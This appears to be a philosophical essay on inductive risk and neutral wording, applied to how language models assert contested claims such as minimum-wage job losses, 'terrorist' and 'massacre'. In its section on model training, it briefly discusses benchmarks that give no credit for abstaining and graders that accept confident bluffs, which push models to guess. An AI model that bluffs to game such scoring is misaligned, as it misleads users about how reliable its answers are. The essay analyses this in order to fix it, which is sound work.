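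Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that justification takes value judgments too. He wasn't impressed by the usual case for this, which was that people need values to have a science at all or to pick a problem, and that scientists are only human. Defenders of value-free science could grant all of it. They could reply that choosing a problem comes before solving it, and that scientists should keep their human failings in check. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgments to do the job. His argument has five steps:

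1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner thought an inspector should demand much stronger evidence to conclude that a drug is free of a lethal dose of some toxin than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug would be far worse by our moral standards. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

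Statisticians make this decision explicitly when they choose a significance level. If a treatment does nothing, a test at the 5 percent level will still show an effect one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook that gave 5, 1 and 0.3 percent as the usual levels and admitted that there was "nothing sacred" about them. He thought that scientists who ignored the value judgment in choosing a level would still make it, only haphazardly, though he didn't claim that they consciously think about ethics when they choose.

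Carl Hempel gave inductive risk its name. In *Science and Human Values*, an essay he reprinted in 1965, he noted that a rule for accepting hypotheses has four possible outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a true one, accepting a false one, or rejecting a false one. Choosing a sensible rule requires deciding how good or bad each outcome is. But Hempel thought that in pure research the relevant values were epistemic, such as having reliable and extensive knowledge, so he drew a weaker conclusion than Rudner did.

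Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, adds that the argument applies only if the evidence leaves the choice open, the scientist can't avoid choosing, and the choice could affect something people care about outside science. Saying how many moons Mars has requires no value judgment, because the evidence settles the number. With the minimum wage, the evidence leaves the choice open and the consequences matter to millions of people, so several replies to Rudner argue that a scientist can avoid choosing.

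### How sure is sure enough

Rudner's fourth step has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let A be the loss from asserting the claim if it is false, and B the loss from withholding it if it is true. Asserting then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × A, and withholding has an expected loss of p × B. Asserting is better when

(1 − p) × A < p × B.

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + B), so the speaker should assert the claim when

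p > A / (A + B).

A speaker who thinks a false assertion is four times as bad as a withheld truth has a probability threshold of 0.8 for asserting a claim. One who thinks they are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5. Suppose both have read the same studies, agree about what the studies show, and believe with probability 0.7 that their state's last minimum-wage increase eliminated few jobs. For the more cautious speaker, asserting this has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, against 0.7 for withholding it, so she writes that the increase "may have eliminated few jobs". For the other speaker, the losses are 0.3 and 0.7, so he states it as fact.

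The formula assumes that asserting a truth and withholding a falsehood do no harm. Without that assumption, the formula keeps the same form, but A becomes how much more harm asserting a falsehood does than withholding it, and B becomes how much more harm withholding a truth does than asserting it.

A speaker who doesn't assert a claim can hedge or say nothing instead of denying it. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore very permissive. It would let people state as fact anything slightly more likely to be true than false. Most of us expect more from a plain assertion, which suggests we think false assertions are several times as bad as withheld truths. A threshold below 0.5 makes no sense as a general rule, because a speaker could then assert both a claim and its denial.

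### What the job-loss estimates support

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published its most recent full estimate of a minimum wage increase in *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023). The bill would have raised the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $17 by July 2029, but Congress didn't pass it. In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, in *The new Congress can’t tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage*, urged the incoming Congress to raise the minimum wage.

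CBO's median estimate was that the bill would eliminate 0.5 million jobs in 2029. Its mean estimate was 0.7 million, or 0.4 percent of the workforce. The mean was higher because CBO saw a significant chance of very large losses. It estimated a one-third chance of a loss between zero and 0.5 million jobs and a one-third chance of a loss between 0.5 million and 1.4 million. The remaining third covers larger losses and any job gains.

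These figures give rough probabilities for various claims. The median loss is half a million jobs, so the chance of a larger loss is one half. The chance of a loss between half a million and 1.4 million is one third, which leaves a one-in-six chance (1/2 − 1/3) of losing more than 1.4 million jobs. The same subtraction on the other side of the median leaves a one-in-six chance that employment would rise.

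| Claim about the $17 minimum | Probability | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would reduce employment | 0.83 | Assert | Assert | Withhold |
| It would cost fewer than 1.4 million jobs | 0.83 | Assert | Assert | Withhold |
| It would cost between zero and 1.4 million jobs | 0.67 | Assert | Withhold | Withhold |
| It would cost more than 1.4 million jobs | 0.17 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

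An opponent of the bill would presumably lead with "it would reduce employment", while a supporter would prefer "it would eliminate fewer than 1.4 million jobs". CBO's figures make these two claims equally probable. A writer who requires a probability of 0.8 before asserting a claim can assert both, and one who requires 0.9 can assert neither. A writer who applies the same threshold to both claims therefore can't assert one and withhold the other.

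### Reporting the probability instead

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first step. He thought that scientists should report only how probable a hypothesis is and, as Schurz also recommends, leave readers to apply their own thresholds. Jeffrey pointed out that the same hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and that how much harm a mistake would do varies between them, so there is no single A and B for the scientist to use. This is an even bigger problem for a chatbot, because a restaurant owner thinking of hiring, a student with an essay due and a legislator's aide may all ask it the same question.

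Rudner had already given much the same answer to this as Brown, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Rudner's version isn't quite convincing, because people can be 70 percent confident of something without first accepting a claim about their confidence. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but tries to complete this part of it by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. People may not choose how strongly they believe something, but they have to decide what to publish.

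CBO did what Jeffrey recommended, and its work shows how many steps it takes to produce a published probability. According to CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, many studies find that changes in the minimum wage have little or no effect on employment, while many others find substantial reductions. CBO had to turn these findings into a range of possible employer responses and assign each a probability. It did the same for future wage growth, since a $17 minimum matters less if wages would have risen anyway. Then it drew 1,000 random combinations of the two and calculated the job losses in each. For the 2023 report, it also changed how it estimates employers' responses.

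The Economic Policy Institute read the literature differently. In *CBO analysis confirms that a $15 minimum wage raises earnings*, it called the job-loss assumptions behind an earlier CBO estimate "inappropriately inflated" and cited a 2019 review in which the median effect on employment across studies of low-wage workers was essentially zero. A model that reports an 83 percent chance of job losses has accepted CBO's reading of the evidence over the institute's.

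Still, I think Jeffrey's proposal helps more than Rudner allowed. If the correct figure is 75 percent, a reader who is told 83 percent is misled, but much less than one who is told "the bill would destroy jobs" and later finds that employment rose. Reporting a probability reduces the harm a mistake can do, so less depends on how the speaker weighs the possible harms.

### Thresholds that come from inquiry itself

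Isaac Levi kept Rudner's first step and rejected the fourth. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), he distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. An inspector may believe a batch of vaccine is safe and still test it again before anyone injects a child. If the aim is only to find the truth, A is how bad it is to believe a falsehood and B is how bad it is to remain ignorant, and neither depends on harm to children or on profits. Levi thought scientists who commit to the standards of their field need no further value judgment to decide what to accept.

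Wanting the truth doesn't determine how much ignorance to accept in order to avoid an error. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal about once in 3.5 million tries, while most social scientists accept one in twenty. Some of the difference has epistemic reasons, since physicists look for a signal in many places and can collect more data. But the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who popularised the convention that a study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, defended it by saying that false alarms are about four times as serious as missed effects. This is the same 4-to-1 judgment as the cautious speaker's, and many researchers now follow it without knowing where it came from.

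Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend a position close to Levi's. They argue that inductive risk adds nothing to fallibilism, the view that people can know things without conclusive evidence, and that fallibilism alone doesn't refute value-free science. They also think Rudner's followers misunderstand significance levels. A significance test helps researchers decide whether the patients in one experiment really differed from the control group. It doesn't settle whether smoking causes cancer. Scientists establish that by using many methods to rule out other explanations. If evidence can't settle a question, they see no reason to expect social values to do better, because people find it harder to agree on values than on evidence.

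This is persuasive about science over several decades, but a model has to answer today, and economists have not ruled out the other explanations for what happens to jobs after a minimum-wage increase. Uygun Tunç and Tunç mention a narrower reading of the argument, in which it is a problem mainly for policy advice and perhaps for science done in a hurry. That reading probably still covers a model answering a voter's question about the minimum wage, since doing so is a lot like giving policy advice.

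Dressel's conclusion lies between Levi's and Rudner's. He imagines an ideal scientist who always maximises expected utility, and argues that nothing forces this scientist to use non-epistemic values in a way that refutes value-free science. But he thinks the scientist *should* sometimes use them. He takes seriously the worry that scientists would then be making other people's decisions for them, and objects in particular to values that, without people's consent, rule out options they care about. Chatbot users are in that position if they don't know what threshold the chatbot applies.

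### Hedging until the claim is safe

Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, suggested in 2013 that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. An economist can write that a $17 minimum wage might eliminate anywhere from no jobs to well over a million, instead of writing that it would eliminate half a million. Under the formula, a claim with a probability of 0.999 should be asserted unless a false assertion would be more than 999 times as bad as a withheld truth. Few people weigh the two errors that unequally, so their disagreements about values no longer affect what the economist should write.

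Hedging makes an estimate less useful, since a legislator can do little with "anywhere from none to well over a million." It also relies on words for probability, which are coarse. Steele generalises Rudner's argument by considering the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "more likely than not" for anything above 50 percent. A scientist whose estimate is "somewhere between 60 and 70 percent" has to pick one of them. "Likely" may overstate the danger and "more likely than not" may understate it, so the scientist has to consider which mistake would be worse. This is a smaller version of the choice Rudner described.

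### Choices that come before the probability

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject the value-free ideal, but in 2016 they questioned whether Rudner's inductive-risk argument undermines it, because the argument still relies on the assumption that values have no proper role in determining what the evidence is. On Rudner's account, the scientist first weighs the evidence and then asks whether it is enough.

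Heather Douglas had already looked for value judgments earlier in the process. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she discussed experiments in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were ambiguous. Calling a doubtful growth a tumour could exaggerate the danger and lead to needless regulation of industry, while calling it harmless could leave people exposed to a carcinogen.

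The researchers also had to choose how to extend their results to low doses. In one model, dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, and in another, the risk rises in a straight line from zero. Uygun Tunç and Tunç point out that the studies had too few animals to tell the two models apart, and that larger studies would have cost considerably more. Several people had already decided how to handle doubtful cases before anyone could report a probability that dioxin causes cancer at low doses.

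Schurz's suggestion of leaving borderline growths out of the statistics only partly solves the problem, because it makes dioxin look safer if most of the doubtful livers come from rats that received high doses. A better precaution is to have pathologists read the slides without knowing which rats received dioxin. A strict pathologist and a lenient one may still count different numbers of tumours, but each will apply the same standard to both groups of rats.

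### One high threshold for every audience

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, accepts that thresholds depend on values but doesn't think scientists should adjust them to each situation. In 2015, he argued that scientists who speak to the public should use a fixed, high threshold, because their audience holds many different values and they will never meet most of the people in it. Even people who are very worried about false assertions can then rely on what scientists say, without having to find out what the scientists value.

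A high threshold for asserting claims hurts people who would have acted on weaker evidence. A cashier who wants early warning of layoffs may prefer to hear about a danger that is 70 percent probable, but a scientist with a threshold of 95 percent won't assert it. None of the claims in the table would pass that threshold either.

John's proposal of a high threshold for stating something as fact suits a language model rather well. A model's audience is even more varied than a scientist's, and a model can make up for much of what the threshold excludes by giving the probability of anything it doesn't state as fact. Users can also ask follow-up questions, which is hard to do with a journal article. But choosing a high threshold still gives more weight to the people whom false assertions would hurt than to those who would have benefited from hearing more.

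### Where language models get their thresholds

Developers rarely write down an assertion threshold for a model. The threshold results from decisions at several stages of training, many of them made without politics in mind.

The developer first chooses text for the model to learn from. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out web pages that resembled a collection it already considered good. A stricter filter removes more falsehoods but also more truths. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that models can reproduce errors in their training text, and shows that they also make errors about rare facts when the text is accurate. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage of training. A filter that removes most of the sources for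 a finding may therefore make the model less reliable about it, even if one accurate source remains.

Developers then use human or automated graders to mark the model's answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a grader that looks for an exact match will mark a valid answer wrong if it is missing from the reference list. Kalai and colleagues add that a language model used as a grader may accept a confident bluff. Grading an answer about the minimum wage means judging an unclear case, much as a pathologist does with a doubtful slide. If the reference answer is "few jobs", a model that answers "between zero and 1.4 million" may lose points for being careful.

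The scoring rule affects the threshold most directly. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, so A is zero, the threshold is zero, and a model does best by always guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is greater than a target t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. A target of 0.8 gives a penalty of 4, the same ratio as the cautious speaker's.

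Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake would do, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Jeffrey had made a similar complaint about Rudner's argument. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), they call tests that state the threshold "open rubric" evaluations.

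A model can have a threshold even if nobody gives it one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers let Gemma 27B, a Google model, decline to answer questions without telling it how confident it should be to answer. Over 1,000 trials, it tended to decline only when its confidence fell below about 39 percent. By the formula, a speaker with this threshold would be treating a wrong answer as about 0.63 times as bad as withholding a right one. It's unlikely that anyone at Google chose that ratio.

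Developers can also train a model to follow a threshold that the user sets, although early attempts failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training method compares several responses to the same question. The method takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for that question, and divides by the spread of the rewards. When some responses are wrong and the rest are refusals, the division cancels out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so a nine-point penalty has the same effect on training as a one-point penalty.

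He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards and penalties for high targets, which would otherwise have dominated training. The scaling doesn't change the threshold, because multiplying A and B by the same number leaves A/(A + B) unchanged. As they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19 to about 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to about 81 percent.

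The model responded to the target, but at 0.9 its accuracy was well below the 90 percent the user had asked for. A threshold is reliable only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 percent of the claims to which it assigns an 80 percent probability are true. Researchers can check calibration on mathematics and trivia, where they have the answers, but they can't check it in the same way on a claim like "the increase cost few jobs", which has no established answer. A model that is well calibrated on algebra may not be on labour economics.

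Much of what a model says about politics also falls between an answer and a refusal. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to express uncertainty. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday might say "sometime in autumn", which is Betz's strategy of weakening a claim until it is safe. Giving a numerical confidence level every time would be more precise, but it can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a speaker who is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. If a model uses words instead, its developer faces Steele's problem of deciding what "likely" should mean.

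Claims about models carry inductive risk too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which researchers used machine learning to predict how people's lives would turn out, with disappointing results. Wrongly concluding that lives are hard to predict could make social policy less effective, while the opposite mistake could waste public money and harm the people the policies were meant to help. A developer that announces its model is calibrated has to weigh similar risks.

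### When one threshold is fair to both sides

People on opposite sides of an issue often want different thresholds for different claims. Suppose an opponent of the $17 minimum thinks that false reassurance about jobs is nine times as bad as withholding a true one, but that a false warning about jobs is just as bad as withholding a true one. The opponent's threshold is then 0.9 for "it would eliminate fewer than 1.4 million jobs" and 0.5 for "it would reduce employment". If each claim has a probability of 0.83, the opponent will assert only that the bill would reduce employment. A supporter with the opposite priorities will assert only that it would eliminate fewer than 1.4 million jobs, even though both have applied the formula correctly to the same evidence.

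A model that uses a threshold of 0.8 for both claims favours neither. Its developer has still made a value judgment by counting mistakes in either direction equally, but this judgment doesn't favour supporters or opponents, so the linking premise fails here. The threshold can also be higher for some topics than for others, as Rudner's examples of the drug and the belt buckles suggest it should be. Neutrality of procedure requires only that the threshold not depend on which side a claim helps.

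A single threshold isn't enough, because a developer can apply it evenly and still estimate the probabilities unevenly. If the model accepts any published study that finds small job losses but requires three replications of one that finds large losses, the bias is in the probability estimates instead of the threshold. The model also has to describe claims that fall below the threshold consistently, which it fails to do if it introduces one side's 70 percent claim with "probably" and the other's with "critics allege."

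Developers should be particularly careful about borrowing thresholds from published research, because a significance test doesn't treat "the increase reduced employment" and "the increase didn't reduce employment" alike. The test limits false alarms to 5 percent, but a study that follows Cohen's convention will miss a real effect of the size it was designed to detect 20 percent of the time, and smaller studies will miss it more often. If a model makes the first claim whenever a study finds a significant effect and the second whenever a study doesn't, it applies a much lower standard to the second, since the study may simply have been too small to detect an effect.

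Even a well-designed threshold for stating claims as fact won't be neutral in effect. Suppose a model requires a probability of 0.95 before it states either that dioxin causes cancer at low doses or that dioxin is safe at low doses, and the evidence supports neither claim that strongly. The model will report that nobody knows. That answer helps the manufacturer in a country that bans chemicals only after someone proves them harmful, but it helps the people who want a ban in a country that requires proof of safety first.

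## Whether neutral words are available

A writer who has decided that a claim is probable enough to state as fact still has to choose words for it. The developers' instructions on wording assume that neutral words exist, which is plainly true for squares and wombats but may not be for wars, regimes and customs.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples included treachery, brutality and courage. He called such concepts "world-guided", because whether they apply depends on what happened, and "action-guiding", because if one applies, somebody usually has a reason to act. If a witness says that a guard treated prisoners brutally, a judge can check the claim against the evidence, and if it is true, someone should probably stop the guard.

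Thin concepts such as good and wrong evaluate a thing but reveal little else about it. If we hear only that Max did something wrong, we don't know whether he robbed a bank or forgot a birthday. If we hear that he did something selfish, we also know that he put himself ahead of other people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. Sometimes a thick word, which both describes and evaluates, has a more neutral alternative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts "murder", which implies condemnation, with "killing", which need not.

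Some words have a slant without being thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "athletic" and "chocolatey" as descriptive words that people often use as praise, and "few" in "cost few jobs" is probably more like these. It sounds like good news only because the sentence is about losing jobs, whereas "few workers got a raise" sounds like bad news.

### Whether the two parts come apart

In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that some descriptions commit us to an evaluation. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it was rude, and "rude" is a term of disapproval. If she was right, a model that gave only the description would still be committed to the criticism.

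R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, replied that the same reasoning would force anyone who accepts that a man is German to accept an ethnic slur for him and the contempt it expresses. People who don't feel the contempt just say "German". Hare conceded that words like "rude" rarely have a ready neutral equivalent, but he thought a speaker could always make one, if only by putting the word in quotation marks or saying it in a certain tone of voice. Foot argued that merely avoiding a word doesn't stop it from applying. Someone who hates the word "prune" and insists on "dried plum" is still talking about prunes.

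Simon Blackburn also thinks we can separate a word's description from its evaluation. He considers people who call adult women "cute", and who admire or envy an infantile, unthreatening appearance. An objector wants to agree that a woman has this appearance but deny that there is anything admirable about it. Blackburn thinks the objector couldn't do this if the description and the admiration were inseparable. He also points out that the evaluation can reverse while the description stays the same. For example, "frugal" is usually a compliment, but not for someone whose main job is hospitality.

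John McDowell argued that the description in a word like "chaste" can't be separated from the approval. If it could, an outsider who didn't share a community's outlook could learn the description, ignore the approval, and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought the outsider couldn't do this. Someone who has no idea why sexual restraint would matter to anyone might memorise which dresses and dances the community calls chaste, but would have nothing to go on when the next case is a joke or a widow's second marriage. Williams accepted the argument but allowed that an anthropologist could apply the word correctly without sharing the outlook, though only by imagining what it is like to hold it.

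Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue against any sharp divide between facts and values. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he considered a historian who writes that a monarch was exceptionally cruel, or that the cruelties of a regime provoked rebellions. The historian is both condemning the regime and explaining why people rebelled. Replacing "cruel" with "caused great pain" spoils the explanation, because surgeons before anaesthetics caused great pain but were not usually cruel, and some very cruel acts cause no obvious pain.

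Language models are an odd case for McDowell's argument. A model can use "chaste" competently in new cases without having grown up in any community. But it learned the word from many sentences by people who cared about chastity or objected to it, so its competence doesn't show that anyone could master the word from a neutral description.

### Two ways to answer McDowell

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) accept that the outsider would fail but deny that this makes thick concepts indivisible. On their analysis, calling an act courageous means roughly that:

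- the act is good;
- the agent accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh it; and
- this feature makes any act that has it good.

The analysis contains two evaluations, one of the whole act and one inside the description, since somebody has to judge which goals are good enough to outweigh the harm. An outsider who doesn't know what the community considers worth dying for can't predict whether it will call a duellist courageous. The word does have separate parts, but the purely descriptive part ("accepted a risk for some goal") covers many acts the community wouldn't call courageous.

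Some words leave even more open. Elstein and Hurka take "distributively just" to mean that a distribution is good because of certain features of how it shares things out, but the phrase doesn't specify which ones. A socialist and a libertarian can therefore both use it correctly and apply it to opposite tax systems.

Pekka Väyrynen (2013) thinks that the evaluation usually isn't part of the word's meaning. People who reject the morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but also to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or ask "Is Isolde chaste?" The last two don't assert that she is chaste, so if the approval were part of what the word asserts, it should disappear too. Speakers can also set the usual evaluation aside. The philosopher Matti Eklund imagines someone who enjoyed a carnival but complains that it wasn't lewd and hopes it will be next year.

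Väyrynen concludes that the evaluation is normally "not at issue". Hearers take it for granted because they know that people who use the word mostly share a certain outlook. It becomes the topic of conversation only when somebody challenges it.

Some of the linguistic evidence counts against Väyrynen. It sounds wrong to say that taking the last piece of cake is selfish but not bad in any way, and experiments by Willemsen and Reuter (2021) found that most people agree. This is easy to explain if badness is part of what "selfish" means, because the speaker has then contradicted themselves. Väyrynen replies that hearers may let a speaker suspend an evaluation indirectly, as with the carnival, even if they resist a flat denial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted view is still that the evaluation is part of the meaning.

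### What this means for an instruction to use neutral words

If Hare and Blackburn are right, a model can in principle always obey the instruction by writing out a description and leaving the evaluation to the reader, though the text will be longer and sometimes clumsy. If McDowell and Putnam are right, the model will sometimes have to leave out something true. For example, a history of a rebellion that avoids "cruel" and all its synonyms would explain the rebellion less well.

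Elstein and Hurka's analysis suggests a compromise for many cases. A model can write that a striker risked prison to raise other workers' pay, and let readers decide whether the goal was worth the risk. This description leaves out the word "courageous" but gives readers nearly everything they need to decide whether to use it.

Väyrynen's view has the most awkward consequences for a developer. If a word's slant comes from what audiences know about the people who use it, the slant can change when different people start using it, and no list of neutral words will stay correct for long. Hedging doesn't remove the slant either. A model that writes "it is unclear whether this was a massacre" expresses doubt about whether the word applies, but still evokes everything the audience associates with it.

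These philosophers disagree more about theory than about practice. Even those who think description and evaluation are separable mostly accept that no short neutral phrase will match "cruel" in every context. But a model only needs a phrase for the particular regime or attack it is describing. That is much easier, though whether it can find one has to be checked case by case.

One way to check whether a neutral word is available is to replace the suspect word with the most specific description that people on each side would accept as accurate. The writer can then see what information the sentence has lost and whether the replacement itself favours a side. Changing "The increase destroyed jobs" to "employment fell by 0.4 percent" makes the sentence more informative, and although the two sides may dispute the number, they have no reason to dispute the wording. Changing "He murdered his brother"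 to "he killed his brother" loses the fact that the killing was deliberate and unlawful, but the writer can restore it by adding that he planned it for a week and that a jury convicted him.

### "Terrorist" and "militant"

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has had a rule on using the word "terrorist" for decades. *BBC defends decision not to use word ‘terrorist’ in Hamas reporting* (Tobitt, 2023) quotes the version in force when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Under that version, journalists were not to use the word without attribution, because it carries a value judgment and "can be a barrier rather than an aid to understanding". They were to describe what happened instead, and call the people responsible something more specific, such as "bomber", "gunman", "kidnapper" or "militant".

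One BBC headline that week said that Hamas militants had "killed families in their homes". If the BBC had instead written "terrorists" without describing the attack, readers would have learned that the attackers used violence for political ends, probably against civilians. The actual headline made clear that the victims were civilians, and few readers needed telling that Hamas has political aims. The description therefore conveyed almost everything that "terrorists" would have, and added some detail. It left out the classification, which has legal consequences because Britain has banned Hamas as a terrorist organisation and supporting it is a crime there.

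Critics of the rule think the classification is a fact and the BBC should report it as one. BBC Watch's *The BBC and definition of terrorism* (2019) rejects the excuse that nobody has defined terrorism, because the British government has a definition and Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, has adopted it. This is a fair point against anyone who says the word has no descriptive content. But the definition, in the Terrorism Act 2000, is very broad. It covers serious violence intended to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that it can include rebels who attack soldiers in a civil war. A broadcaster that applied it consistently would have to call many rebel armies terrorists, including some that Britain has supported. If it applied the definition only to groups its audience condemns, it would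 again be making a value judgment.

Reaction's *The BBC has blundered* objects instead that withholding an accurate term is also a value judgment. But John Simpson, a veteran BBC correspondent, holds that calling someone a terrorist means "taking sides". Both could be right, because when politicians and other broadcasters are all using a word, audiences also draw conclusions about those who don't.

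"Militant" does worse on the test than "gunman" or "kidnapper". It applies equally to someone who attacks only soldiers, so it omits the attacks on civilians that led people to use "terrorist", and it adds no other fact. Grant Shapps, then Britain's defence secretary, insisted that Hamas's members were "not militants" but terrorists "pure and simple". A complainant told New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority that calling them "mere" militants trivialised what they had done.

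The BBC later partly agreed. On 20 October 2023 it told the Board of Deputies, which represents British Jews, that it no longer called Hamas militants, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *BBC will no longer use the term 'militants' to describe Hamas* (2023). A spokesperson told Fox News that the BBC had been finding the word "a less accurate description" as events developed. The BBC would instead write "Hamas", or call the group a terrorist organisation proscribed by the British government and others. The plain name is a good substitute because it identifies the group exactly and even Hamas's enemies use it.

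The wording of the BBC's rule on "terrorist" has become stricter. In the 2000s its controller of editorial policy, Whittle, quoted a version under which journalists had only to "try to avoid" the term without attribution. In 2025 the BBC's complaints unit ruled against a presenter who had called Hamas a "terror group" in a broadcast on 15 June, according to JNS's *BBC censures presenter for calling Hamas a terror group*. The unit quoted guidelines under which the word "should only be used with attribution", and it saw "no material difference" between "terror group" and "terrorist group", according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *BBC rebukes presenter for calling Hamas a terror group*.

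On 2 December 2026 the BBC's board appointed Jonathan Stephens, a former senior civil servant, to lead an independent review of its coverage of the Israel-Gaza conflict up to October 2025. Katz (2026) notes in *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage* that supporters and critics of Israel have both accused the broadcaster of bias. Complaints from both sides don't prove it has been neutral, since it could have been unfair to each on different occasions. The five-member panel will examine impartiality, accuracy and balance, and expects to take 12 months, according to the Palestinian news agency Safa's *صحفيو "بي بي سي" أُمروا بوصف حماس بـ"الإرهابية".. والهيئة تفتح تحقيقًا* (2026).

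### The massacre in Beijing

OpenAI's approved answer on Tiananmen Square calls the killings of 1989 a "massacre" and adds that the events are "also known as the June Fourth Incident". To apply the test, we can replace "massacre" with "soldiers shot and killed hundreds of unarmed people, and possibly thousands". Estimates of the death toll range from the Chinese government's figure of about 300, which includes soldiers, to several thousand.

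The longer version loses almost nothing, and it can correct a mistake, because the usual name for the event obscures the fact that most of the killing took place on the streets leading to the square. So the description can be separated from the evaluation here, as Hare would expect, and a model with room for a full sentence could do without the word.

It doesn't follow that the model should. Chinese officials who object to "massacre" dispute both what happened, which evidence can settle, and how to judge it. In 2019 China's defence minister described the protests as political turbulence and the decision to stop them as correct. Whether this makes the word contested depends on who counts as informed. As OpenAI's sample answer points out, censorship has kept many people in China from learning about the killings. Among people who know that soldiers fired on unarmed crowds, relatively few think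 "massacre" is unfair.

"Incident" fails the test badly. It could refer to a scuffle or a traffic accident, so a reader who knows nothing about 1989 wouldn't learn that anyone died. It is harmless as a second name, and useful because people searching for Chinese sources will need it. A model that used only this name would be choosing the mildest word available and helping the side that wants people to forget.

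### The jirga

The other answer concerns jirgas in Afghanistan. OpenAI rejects a reply that calls a jirga a "tribal council" and adds that modern courts should probably replace it. The approved reply calls it a "traditional council of elders", valued for "locally trusted, culturally rooted decisions". It mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism for "not aligning with" national law or human rights standards, and ends by saying jirgas remain important to many communities for preserving "tradition and social cohesion".

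The rejected answer should fail because it gives an opinion that the user didn't ask for. But the approved answer also contains value judgments. Most of its thick words are complimentary, which makes them easier to overlook. "Locally trusted" could become "many people take disputes to a jirga rather than to a court", which is more precise and leaves open whether they trust the jirga or have no court nearby. "Elders" could become "senior men", since jirgas have traditionally excluded women. "Senior men" is more informative, although some Pashtuns might find it disrespectful.

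OpenAI's phrase about "not aligning with" human rights standards leaves out the most. It is so mild that a reader could think the problem is procedural. Some jirgas have settled feuds by ordering one family to give a girl in marriage to the other. That sentence contains no thick words and no verdict, but it would probably affect readers more than anything in the approved answer.

OpenAI may have caused this by giving the model two conflicting instructions. The model should avoid subjective terms, but when it presents less mainstream traditions it should provide cultural context that "represents the group with respect". Calling an answer respectful is a value judgment, and members of the group may disagree about it. The men on a jirga and a girl they have given away in marriage are all Pashtun, but an answer that is respectful to the men may not be respectful to her.

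### Three kinds of result

The test has three possible outcomes, and a writer should respond differently to each. Often a neutral substitute exists, and the writer can use it. Sometimes every substitute loses some information, but the writer can attribute the loaded word to someone. For some things, every available word is associated with one side.

| Word | Replacement | What the reader loses | Result |
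|---|---|---|---|
| "destroyed jobs" | "employment fell by 0.4 percent" | Nothing | Clean substitute |
| "massacre" | "soldiers shot and killed hundreds of unarmed people" | A short name for the event | Clean substitute, given a full sentence |
| "locally trusted" | "many people take disputes to a jirga rather than to a court" | Nothing that the writer could support | Clean substitute |
| "terrorist" | "gunmen who killed families in their homes" | The legal classification | Attribution works |
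| "Londonderry" | "Derry" | Nothing | Both words are partisan |
| "unborn child" | "fetus" | Nothing about biology | Both words are partisan |

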